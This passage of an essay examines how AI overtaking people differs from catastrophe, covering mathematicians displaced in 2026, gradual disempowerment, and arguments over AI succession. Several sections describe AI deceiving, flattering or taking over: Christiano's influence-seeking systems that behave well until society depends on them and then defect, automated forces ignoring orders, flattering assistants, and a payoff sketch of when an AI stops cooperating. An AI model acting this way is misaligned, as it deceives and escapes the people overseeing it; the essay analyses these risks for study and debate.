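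A ban on computers therefore protects a Go tournament much better than it could a list of open problems. If some mathematicians refuse to use AI, someone else can still use it to solve the problem they are working on. Aaronson considers it "totally untenable" to demand that nobody spoil mathematicians' fun this way. He argues that open problems are there for anyone to solve, and that nobody could enforce such a rule once anyone with an AI subscription has access to similar abilities.

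The difference is smaller for people who do mathematics mainly to understand it. A student can still enjoy working out a centuries-old proof, and a researcher can look for a better one. Klainerman points out that some of the most valuable new methods were at first used for little more than proving old theorems. Cartesian geometry, for example, gave new proofs of familiar facts before it helped lead to calculus. But universities mostly reward researchers for being first, so people with research careers are more exposed to competition from AI than people who study mathematics out of interest.

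### Klainerman's two questions

Klainerman asks in his title whether AI will kill everyone or only make mathematicians obsolete. He thinks it will do neither, and he argues against each possibility separately.

He argues that the fear of extinction depends on AI that keeps improving itself without human help. Existing systems can rewrite parts of their own software and test the changes, but people still set the goals and the tests. He compares this to biology, where researchers have made many components of life but have never assembled a living cell from ordinary chemicals. He also doubts that training could produce new scientific concepts, because he cannot see what score would have rewarded a system for moving from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

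On obsolescence, he argues that mathematicians do much more than prove theorems. This answer would hold even if the first answer were wrong about how far AI will improve at proofs, because he allows for AI taking over all of them.

His remedies differ too. To protect mathematicians, he proposes an academic consortium that would give researchers powerful AI tools and guarantee that nobody trains on their unpublished ideas. He also wants better rules on credit and new ways to train students. He treats making AI reliable as ordinary engineering. He calls the fear that a superintelligence might escape control "a different concern", which arises only because companies want to build one, and he proposes building useful tools instead.

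However, both of his arguments rely heavily on the claim that AI will not develop new concepts, and this claim matters much more for mathematicians than for the risk of extinction. None of the skills Irving thinks an AI would need to kill everyone, such as hacking and persuasion, requires an idea as original as Galois's. An AI could therefore be extremely dangerous even if mathematicians were still better at forming concepts. It could also be far better than them at everything in mathematics without being dangerous to anyone.

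### How losing first place differs from a catastrophe

The case of mathematics helps to separate worries about human centrality from worries about catastrophe.

| | Loss of centrality | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Being the most capable, being needed or being in charge | Their lives, or any chance of regaining control |
| Whom it harms | First the people whose work or status depended on it, while others may benefit | Nearly everyone, including people who never used AI |
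| Whether people can reverse it | Often in part, for example by reserving some tasks for humans | No |
| What evidence would reveal it | Test results, hiring, and who makes the decisions | Beforehand, signs such as hidden goals or attacks on computer systems; afterwards it is too late |
| What would help | Rules on credit, jobs and training, and on what people should decide themselves | Alignment, limits on what AI can access, and defences against weapons |

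The two overlap when people stop being in charge. That is a catastrophe only if it happens against their wishes and they can never regain control. People might also lose economic and political influence so gradually that it would be hard to tell whether they had agreed to it.

Even the loss of first place is only partly reversible. If every AI system stopped working tomorrow, people would again be the best at proving theorems, but the problems that AI had solved would stay solved, and students who had left the field might not come back.

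Another difference is that mathematicians needed no special test to know that AI had overtaken them, while a misaligned AI preparing a takeover might give no visible sign. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, looked at the list on the morning after the release and saw almost all the major open problems in the field.

Most remedies for one problem do little for the other. For example, Klainerman's consortium would not stop a takeover, and a better monitor for AI agents would not help Bradford's students find a career. Pacing is an exception, because slower progress would give safety researchers more time and also give mathematicians time to change how they train and hire people. Wilton compares the October release to a tsunami that mathematicians had no time to prepare for.

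Someone can worry about what AI does to both mathematics and civilisation, and still consider the risk to civilisation more important. Aaronson wants mathematicians to press AI companies to treat their field better and, "much more consequentially", to pace progress, solve alignment and prevent a catastrophe for civilisation. Häggström (2026) writes in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* that he found problems on OpenAI's list that he had tried and failed to solve decades earlier. He says he needs more time to take this in, and devotes the essay to the debate about AI risk.

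AI overtook people in mathematics without harming them, but this is little reassurance about other fields. A proof does nothing by itself, and a wrong one usually just wastes some time. Computers can also check many proofs, however strange they are. But an AI that is better than people at breaking into computers can do damage immediately, as the incidents of the same summer showed.

### Why aligned AI would still overtake people

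Whether AI surpasses people depends on what it can do, while alignment concerns what it tries to do. If OpenAI's model had been perfectly aligned with the company's wishes, it would still have proved the Unique Games Conjecture when OpenAI asked it to, and Moshkovitz would still have lost her problem. A perfectly aligned superintelligence would never take over against its users' wishes, but it would still be better than people at almost everything.

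An aligned AI would leave some work to people if its developers or users asked it to, but they may want something different from the people it is about to overtake. OpenAI wanted proofs that Wilton would have preferred to leave to mathematicians. To keep a field for humans, nearly everyone with access to a capable AI would have to agree not to use it there. Better alignment does not solve this problem of cooperation between people.

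Alignment might even speed up the loss. People are reluctant to rely on a system that cheats or ignores instructions. If they could trust it completely, they would have less reason to keep doing the work themselves.

Alignment would not prevent every catastrophe either. An AI that faithfully obeyed a terrorist could help to make a weapon, so alignment with users removes only the danger that comes from the AI's own goals. Humans can thus keep or lose their central place with or without a catastrophe:

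| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep their central place** | AI spreads slowly as a tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect | Someone uses an AI that is worse than people at most things to make a disease that kills hundreds of millions, and the survivors are still in charge |
| **Humans lose much of it** | Mathematicians in 2026, within one field; almost everyone in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | The race ending of *AI 2027*, in which people first become obsolete and then die |

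Solving alignment would make the bottom right cell much less likely, but people could still end up in the bottom left. Whether they should mind is a moral question that cannot be resolved through alignment research.

Being overtaken by AI could also make a catastrophe harder to prevent. When Moshkovitz could not follow the proof of her conjecture, she could ask another AI for help, and Lean had already checked the result. If people could no longer follow alignment research, no program could yet check it for them as Lean checks proofs.

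## Losing influence without a takeover: gradual disempowerment

AI overtook mathematicians in 2026, but they can still vote and their government still needs their taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if AI replaced people in nearly every field. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes, consent and attention. If AI took over these roles, the pressure to serve people would weaken, even if no AI tried to seize power.

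People also steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. But David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, thinks the systems serve people's interests mainly because they depend on people. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told the podcast 80,000 Hours in January 2026.

### The economy, the state and culture

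Most people get their share of economic output through wages, and about 60% of American output goes to labour. Economists point out that people could still find some paid work alongside far better machines, because hiring them would free the machines for more valuable tasks. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but expects the trouble of employing people to outweigh the gain. Companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and he thinks adults will come to look just as unreliable. A hospital that wanted to keep its human surgeons would seem to be risking patients' lives.

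For a while most people might live better than they do now, because AI would make goods and services cheap. But they would lose the insurance that being able to work provides, so they would depend more on the state while it came to depend less on them. Someone who can work can recover from losing all their savings, but someone who lives on investments or benefits may not be able to.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries mainly because free people made those states richer and stronger. If machines did the work, a government could neglect its citizens without falling behind its rivals. It might even have a reason to restrict its citizens. If everyone lived on a basic income, people could get more only by campaigning for bigger payments to their own group, and Duvenaud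 expects such politics to be unstable. A government that responded by limiting its citizens' political influence would also weaken their influence over the economy, since governments decide who may own property and how much of AI's profits to share.

The cultural mechanism is harder to picture. Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to spread them, so those that badly harmed their followers tended to die out. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. AI systems could pass ideas to each other, so an idea could spread however bad it was for humans. Clickbait shows how a culture can get worse without anyone wanting it to. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its makers know it is poor, but a maker who switches to something better loses the audience. Giving every maker an obedient AI would leave that incentive in place.

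Culture would in turn affect the economy and the state. If most people came to believe that letting humans make important decisions was irresponsible, companies would replace their staff sooner and voters would object less. Duvenaud imagines that people might even come to see demands to reserve land or income for humans as prejudice.

These links could also work in people's favour. Voters who own shares can defend their property, and people with money can pay for a culture that suits them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to turn these links against people, because a company or country that kept humans involved for their own sake would lose ground to one that did not.

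### An illustration: a state that stops living on wages

Suppose a state gets 60% of its revenue from taxing human labour. AI then takes over most work, and that share falls to 5%. Total revenue stays the same because the state taxes AI companies instead.

| Event | Effect on revenue at 60% | Effect on revenue at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all workers strike for a year | Falls by 30% | Falls by 2.5% |
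| A tenth of all workers emigrate | Falls by 6% | Falls by 0.5% |
| The state spends 3% of its revenue on better schools, which raise earnings by a tenth | Net gain of 3% | Net loss of 2.5% |

The state's financial dependence on its workers has fallen to a twelfth of what it was. A strike that might once have brought down a government now costs the state only a small part of its budget, and schools no longer pay for themselves in tax revenue. The state also has to please the companies it now depends on. If ten AI companies supplied 80% of its revenue in equal shares, each would supply 8%, more than all the workers together.

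Revenue is only one of a state's reasons to look after its people. The state might still need their votes, and if it taxed sales, it would need them to spend money. It might also keep the schools open because its leaders thought that was right.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use by the token (a small piece of text), compares such a state to countries that depend on oil revenue. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where oil has paid for public services and many government jobs. But Saudis cannot vote out their rulers, so they are a fair example of people who live comfortably and have little say. Norway also has a lot of oil but is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Two countries prove little, but the contrast supports the advice in *Position* to pass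 token taxes before governments lose the incentive to care about their citizens.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano had described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He began by observing that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. A machine can learn to win someone's vote by trying many messages and counting the results, but learning to help that person work out whom to vote for is much harder.

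Christiano expected AI to widen this gap until the pursuit of simple measures steered society, an outcome he called "going out with a whimper". Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors would grow richer on paper, and when they tried to do some good with the money, their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but for a while they really would be getting richer, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. A country that tried to slow down would fall behind.

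In his version, developers have failed to make AI try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI followed its operators' instructions. If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to prevent this.

Gradual disempowerment starts with people losing their central place, which many might welcome, and may end in catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates people's influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low score describes only their influence at one time, not whether they could regain it. People at 0.1 who could still dismiss their AI advisers would have lost much of their central place. If they wanted to dismiss the advisers and never could, that would amount to a permanent takeover, even if no AI had seized power and everyone lived in comfort.

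A slow loss of influence could also end suddenly. Christiano feared that training would produce some AI systems that sought influence and behaved well as long as doing so brought them more of it. Once society depended too heavily on automation to survive a general failure, these systems would have less reason to keep behaving well, and a war or serious cyberattack could set off the collapse. He called this "going out with a bang". He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

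Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow loss of influence followed by a fast one, such as a coup. Today, a man who announces on the radio that he is the new president has to persuade the soldiers, and anyone who knows a soldier can phone to check his claim. A few administrators who controlled an army of robots could stage a coup without persuading anyone.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

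Tom Davidson replies to the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He agrees that people would stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the capital. If AI earns no wages either, all income goes to the human owners. If AI does earn wages, competition between cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%.

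Duvenaud answers that ownership is more fragile than it looks. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but most of the new wealth went to others. In January he noted that ordinary people had no direct way to invest in Anthropic. They have been able to invest directly since November, but they missed the company's rise before then.

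He also doubts that AI systems would go without property forever if they were the most productive and persuasive beings in the economy. If they gained it, people could grow much richer and still lose control. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, and human wealth grows by 5% a year while AI wealth grows by 10%. AI wealth catches up after about 47 years. After a century, people are about 130 times as rich as they were but own 8% of the total. Davidson disputes that AI systems would gain property. He sees no reason why competition would require it, since a person can let an AI invest without supervision and still keep the profits.

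People would also keep the vote. Duvenaud thinks citizens already have little control over their governments, and that their usefulness has protected them more than the vote has. That claim seems too strong, because democracies pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again. But pensioners have the support of workers, nearly all of whom expect to retire, and jobless citizens might lack such allies.

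Duvenaud also mentions the English monarchy, which once had enormous power and became a figurehead. But Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and a later revolt drove out James II, so the monarchy's decline looks at least as much like a series of violent takeovers as a gradual loss of power.

### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power if developers had solved alignment. They would want to know if they were about to lose control, and they could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants. They are also few enough to make a deal, and cooperation would be easier because they would interact repeatedly.

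Duvenaud calls aligned AI the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why it might not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as many did before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let the public have AI that fully serves the public's interests. They already have good reason to stop AI from helping terrorists, and an unpopular government might also stop it from helping people organise effective protests. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had a restricted version.

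How much influence people keep depends largely on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that faithfully served a tax office would try to collect tax, and the minister in charge might have no more influence over it than over the office today. Davidson would ask why the minister did not simply change the AI's goals.

Davidson concludes that the more convincing versions of the argument end either in misaligned AI or in a small group of people holding nearly all the power. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either outcome. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but the billions of people outside the small group could still lose power. Davidson accepts that ordinary market competition could cause this without anyone plotting it.

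Davidson also tried to build the best case for the paper and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and people prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. People who insist on truthful AI use it more cautiously, so they fall behind and become a shrinking minority. The scenario depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years. Davidson doubts this would happen, because millions of fast AIs would be researching alignment the whole time.

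States that no longer needed their citizens would not necessarily turn against them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, argued that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so an AI economy could leave much of it to people while giving up very little. Duvenaud compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government could decide to protect the forest, but without one, each new neighbour has a reason to take a little more of it. He admits that he has no decisive argument against people keeping a small share for ever. If Wiblin is right, extinction is less likely, but people would still have lost their influence, because their survival would depend on someone else's goodwill.

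### Whether people could respond along the way

Davidson would leave most of the work on this problem until later, because the process is slow and people will understand it better, and have better AI to help them, once it has begun. Waiting is more reasonable here than under the "one try" argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, since no single failure is fatal. But people's ability to respond would shrink along with their influence. In the tax illustration, a strike could force a government to change course at the start but would have little effect by the end. Duvenaud describes a race between two trends, in which AI makes it easier for the world to coordinate while humans have less and less say in what it agrees to. People would need to secure their property and political rights while others still had reasons to bargain with them, though a complete solution could wait until after AI surpassed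 them.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks people would fight back well before they lost control. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that beliefs about a technology can change what happens, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause a major social conflict before AI was able to take control.

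The mathematicians who refused to work for AI companies after the October release are an early example of such resistance, although their refusal did not stop others from using AI to solve problems. Jedlička does not estimate how often resistance would succeed. His criticism applies best to the early stages, when workers and voters can still withhold something others need.

### Attempts to measure it

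Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper, have helped Anthropic look for something similar in individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the risk that a user would come to believe something false, hand a moral judgement to the AI, or let it make a personal decision that ought to reflect the user's own values. They did not count losing a skill by itself as disempowerment, such as no longer being able to navigate by the stars because of GPS.

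Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. A few, including one who said "it wasn't me", later regretted sending what it wrote.

Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes only from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so a change in who gave feedback might explain it. Sharma and colleagues also found that users rated the risky conversations more highly than average. A company that trained its AI to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse, which fits Christiano's warning about easy measures.

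The study offers little evidence on whether governments and companies still need people. A citizen who lets Claude write all their love letters could still have influence because the state depends on their taxes, while someone who thinks entirely for themselves could have none. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection, that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If AI had distorted the judgement of the people using it, a growing share of the economy's output would reflect values that nobody really held.

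Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output, separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the share of popular culture that AI produces. The first stage of the disempowerment they describe would also show up in employment, but American employment and wages were still rising in 2026. Finance ministries already record the share of revenue that comes from taxing wages, which is also useful to track. A long fall in that share would be an early sign that a state was coming to need its workers less, and it would appear while workers could still do something about it.

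## Whether humans ought to stay in charge

People who worry about gradual disempowerment assume that humans should keep their influence. Some AI researchers disagree. They expect intelligent machines to run the world eventually, and think people could welcome this much as parents welcome their children growing up.

### Machines as descendants

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this case in *Mind Children* (1988). He often compared the development of machines to evolution. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he likened ordinary industrial machinery to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates. He expected robots that learn like mammals within about half a century.

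When an interviewer suggested that such machines would bring about humanity's demise, Moravec replied that they would be "a continuation of us". According to Elon University, he thought they would no more make people extinct than a new generation of children does. The comparison leaves out that children usually take over as their parents age and die, without killing them.

Moravec's optimism also rests on an assumption about the machines' values. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) wrote that they would learn human skills and "share our goals and values". If so, his picture already includes alignment, although he expected it to happen naturally and did not treat it as a problem to solve.

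Moravec did not expect people to vanish at once. The Futurist (1999) describes the "long, idyllic retirement" he predicted from as early as 2050, when robots would do all the work and people would enjoy great wealth and health. But robots might be so far ahead that people would live like animals in a nature reserve, or like pets. Moravec thought many people would instead move their own minds into machines. For them, succession would not mean replacement if the mind in the machine were still the same person and not merely a copy, but philosophers have never agreed on whether it would be.

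### Sutton's four steps

The best-known defender of succession today is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), he argued that power will inevitably pass to AI or to technologically enhanced humans:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
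2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step proves less than Sutton needs. Countries agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals without agreeing on how to run the world, so they might also agree not to build one technology. The fourth step is doubtful within a species, since the most intelligent people rarely rule, but it is more convincing between species, since chimpanzees have almost no control over what happens to their forests.

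Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton accepts that it could turn out well or badly, but he encourages people to see it positively. He argues that humans have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building one would be a great success. He also takes "the point of view of the universe", in which stars formed out of dust, then planets formed, and then life arose. Living things copy themselves without understanding how their minds work. Designed minds would be a new stage, because their makers would understand them and could deliberately improve them.

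That description fits today's AI badly, because developers cannot yet tell what goals their models have learned. Sutton considers language models a dead end and may be thinking of a different kind of AI. But if language models or something like them take over first, people will have given control of the world to systems they do not understand.

Sutton has repeated his view several times. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that, in a lecture in Singapore, he called AI an "unalloyed good" for the world, though he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he thinks people fear AI partly because it has become so politicised. In a February 2026 talk at UCLA, he again described AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development and warned against central control based on fear.

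### The values behind succession

A defender of succession needs two moral premises to get from "this will happen" to "this would be good". One is that intelligence, or whatever else makes a life valuable, matters equally in a brain or a computer. The other is that preferring humans just because they are human is a bias, like preferring people of one's own race. Sutton comes close to holding both. Rifat recounts in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that in 2023 Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. Sutton also suggested treating some advanced AI systems as citizens instead of tools, and said that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be wrong.

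Many people would accept the first premise in some form. A friendly alien who could suffer would deserve consideration despite not being human. The second premise is harder to accept without limits. Parents can care most about their own children without thinking them better than other children, and most people do not call that prejudice unless the parents harm others for their children's sake.

The premises also don't imply that any successor would be acceptable. Daniel Faggella, whose podcast The Trajectory includes the episode *Richard Sutton*, asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor", which implies that some successors would be unworthy. In the other interview, Patel pressed Sutton on the same point, saying that the Nazis were human but nobody would be happy to hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Kinship with AI would therefore not be enough to make succession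 good.

Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence on who controls nuclear weapons or governments, and that humanity's record is "far from perfect". These points support being open to change, but they hardly justify accepting a particular change before knowing what it is. Patel compared doing so to supporting a revolution in Russia in the 1900s because the tsar governed badly.

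### A successor might have nothing worth valuing

An AI could be extremely intelligent and have no experiences at all. It could run factories and fill the galaxy with machines while nothing there enjoyed or suffered anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. It would be a disaster by the defenders' own standard, because they value minds wherever they occur and this world would contain none that could benefit.

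Experience would not be enough either, because a successor might feel something but care only about increasing a number in its memory, and have no friendship, curiosity or joy. Moravec avoids this problem by assuming that the machines will share human values. Sutton does not assume this, and doubts that there are universal values everyone could agree on.

Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine has experiences, so even someone with no preference for humans has a strong reason to want them to stay in charge for a while. Suppose a machine civilisation would be worth ten times as much as a human one if the machines had experiences and nothing if they did not, and that both are equally likely. Handing over control now would be worth five human civilisations on average. Finding out first, and handing over control only if the machines had experiences, would be worth 5.5. If the chance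 of experience were only 5%, handing over control now would be worth 0.5 and finding out first would be worth 1.45. The calculation leaves out anything lost by waiting, and it assumes that people can find out at all.

### The claim not to be replaced without consent

Existing people have their own interests, regardless of what would be best for the universe. A family may refuse to leave its house even if a larger family would get more use out of it. Likewise, people could admit that a world of machines would contain more happiness and still object to being pushed aside for it.

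Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and called this "a very important point". But this is difficult to reconcile with his four steps. If succession happens because nobody can stop it, people who refuse will be overtaken anyway. A few companies would also decide whether to build the successors, and eight billion people would live with the result. A slow transition would at least give people time to object, but several forecasts made in 2026 allow only a few years.

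Consent does not fully protect people against being replaced. In a debate under the online essay *Alignment and succession*, one participant points out that people could lose their power gradually without anyone violating their property rights. The participant also argues that if everyone may pursue their own desires regardless of what morality requires, succession will probably happen anyway, because AI researchers will pursue theirs by building powerful AI. Each sale or delegation could be voluntary even if hardly anyone would have agreed to the outcome. A right to refuse replacement would therefore have to cover the whole process, perhaps through a vote, and not only each transaction.

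### Leo XIV on responsibility

The Catholic Church objects to handing over power for a different reason. In his encyclical (a letter that sets out Church teaching) *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Pope Leo XIV wrote that AI systems do not live through experiences, have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from the inside what love or responsibility means. He quoted this passage to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October. According to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), the Church's bioethics academy organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

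In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) rejects the idea that the future of AI is already determined. He argues that because people make the technology, they are responsible for guiding it, changing it and sometimes refusing it. He considers a reliable system that serves people more valuable than an extraordinarily powerful one whose effects nobody can properly foresee or control.

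He then argued against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could hide human responsibility and leave victims facing "an entity without a face". He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. His examples include putting someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, where a person risks being reduced to a piece of data. He also urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

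This argument holds even if AI makes decisions as well as people do. If a machine wrongly sends someone to prison, the prisoner needs a person who can explain the decision, admit the mistake and put it right. Without such a person, a company could blame an AI that owns nothing and cannot be punished in any way that matters to it. But making an AI a legal person would not have to let people escape responsibility. Companies are already legal persons, and courts can still hold directors responsible for some of what their companies do.

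The argument also leaves open what people owe to an AI that could suffer. Babies have rights even though nobody holds them responsible for anything. Leo XIV avoids this difficulty by denying that machines have experiences. If he were wrong, people could still be obliged to keep the final decision on prisons and wars, but they would also have duties towards the machines, and Sutton's worry about slavery would be serious.

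### Carlsmith's middle ground

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes both sides' worries seriously in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a 2024 essay series. He asks how beings with different values should treat each other, and when it is right to seek or share power.

Carlsmith begins with an intuitive fear that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. He writes that "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans," though he admits that the reasoning is far from airtight. At Sutton's 2023 talk, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That seems wrong if animals count, since people have wiped out many species, often without meaning to.

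Carlsmith also wants people to treat AIs gently, as possible fellow creatures. But he recalls Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska. His affection did not change the bears' nature, and one killed and ate him.

Carlsmith uses the term "deep atheism" for a basic mistrust of nature and of intelligence on its own, and Yudkowsky is his main example. A deep atheist does not expect a more intelligent being to be kinder, whereas Sutton trusts that the next stage of the universe will be good. Carlsmith has a lot of sympathy for the mistrust, but he warns that it can lead people to want the same extreme control over the universe that a misaligned AI would seek in Yudkowsky's account, so that nothing with different values ever shapes it.

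His proposed solution draws on how people with different values already live together. They don't kill or steal from each other, and they leave each other room, even though they want different things. By this standard, the main fault of an AI that takes over would be that it kills or robs people, not that its values are strange. The standard also applies to humans, so people who insisted on owning every AI forever, even AIs that could suffer, might fail it too.

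However, such restraint is easiest between beings of similar strength. Sutton hopes to make cooperation the natural choice by improving AI's environment instead of changing the AI. But suppose cooperating with people is worth 10 to an AI, taking everything is worth 100, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. If the AI cares only about its own gain, it will stop cooperating once its chance of taking everything rises above 10%. A good environment can lower that chance for a while, but a much more capable AI would need a reason of its own to respect people's boundaries.

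### Living well without being needed

People might agree to give up their work long before they agreed to give up control. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what their lives would be like if they had developed superintelligence safely and governed it well, so that human labour was obsolete. He calls this condition "post-instrumentality", because nobody's effort would be needed for any practical purpose.

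Astral Codex Ten describes most imagined utopias as shallow because they still have problems, such as illness, and only handle them better. In a deep utopia, the problems are gone, along with most ordinary reasons for doing anything. Someone who runs to stay fit could take a treatment instead, and someone who studies to become wiser could have the knowledge put directly into their brain. According to the *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), AI could do almost everything better than people can, including improving their own lives.

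Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could feel great pleasure and have rich experiences of art or nature. They could do things for their own sake, as children do when they play. They could also set themselves goals that require their own effort, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Other people would give them some purposes, as when a woman wants her brother, rather than a better singer, to sing at her wedding.

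The objection is that having an invented purpose is not the same as being needed. Agatonović (2025) points out that work has traditionally been one of the main ways people realise themselves. People who lose their jobs often suffer even if their income continues, and some mathematicians felt this in 2026 when AI solved the problems they had worked on for years. But most people who have lost their work so far lived among others who still had theirs, so their unhappiness may partly reflect lost status. Retired people, who are expected to stop working, often do quite well. People who wanted to be first or indispensable would probably lose the most purpose, while those who enjoyed the activity itself or did it for someone they loved would probably lose the least.

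A happy life without work also depends on who is in charge. In Bostrom's utopia, people have governed the transition well, whereas in the retirement Moravec describes, the robots have all the power and people live comfortably only as long as the robots want them to.

### What each view asks of AI safety

These thinkers seldom say exactly what they would want from developers, but their arguments have different implications:

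| View | Must AI be made safe before it surpasses people? | What "safe" would have to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes, though he expected it to happen anyway | Machines inherit human goals and values |
| Sutton | No, if this means controlling AI's goals from the centre | AI and people live in conditions where cooperation pays and change is voluntary |
| Only a worthy successor | Yes, before it gains power | The successor has experiences and cares about things worth caring about |
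| No replacement without consent | Yes | AI cannot take power that people have not agreed to give it |
| Leo XIV | Yes | People can foresee and control what AI does, and answer for it |
| Carlsmith | Yes, without treating total control as the aim | AI respects people's boundaries, and people respect those of any AI that can be wronged |
| Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* | Yes, since the book starts from a world where this has worked | AI goes on serving people who have nothing to offer in return |

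Some of these standards conflict. An AI that always obeyed its owners might satisfy Leo XIV, but Sutton would consider it a slave if it could suffer. Ordinary alignment tests would not settle whether an AI was a worthy successor, because they measure what it does, not whether it feels anything.

The order in which people decide these questions still matters. If they first build AI that leaves them in charge, they can later give it rights, share power with it or even hand over the world, but once they lose control, they can reconsider only if the AI lets them.
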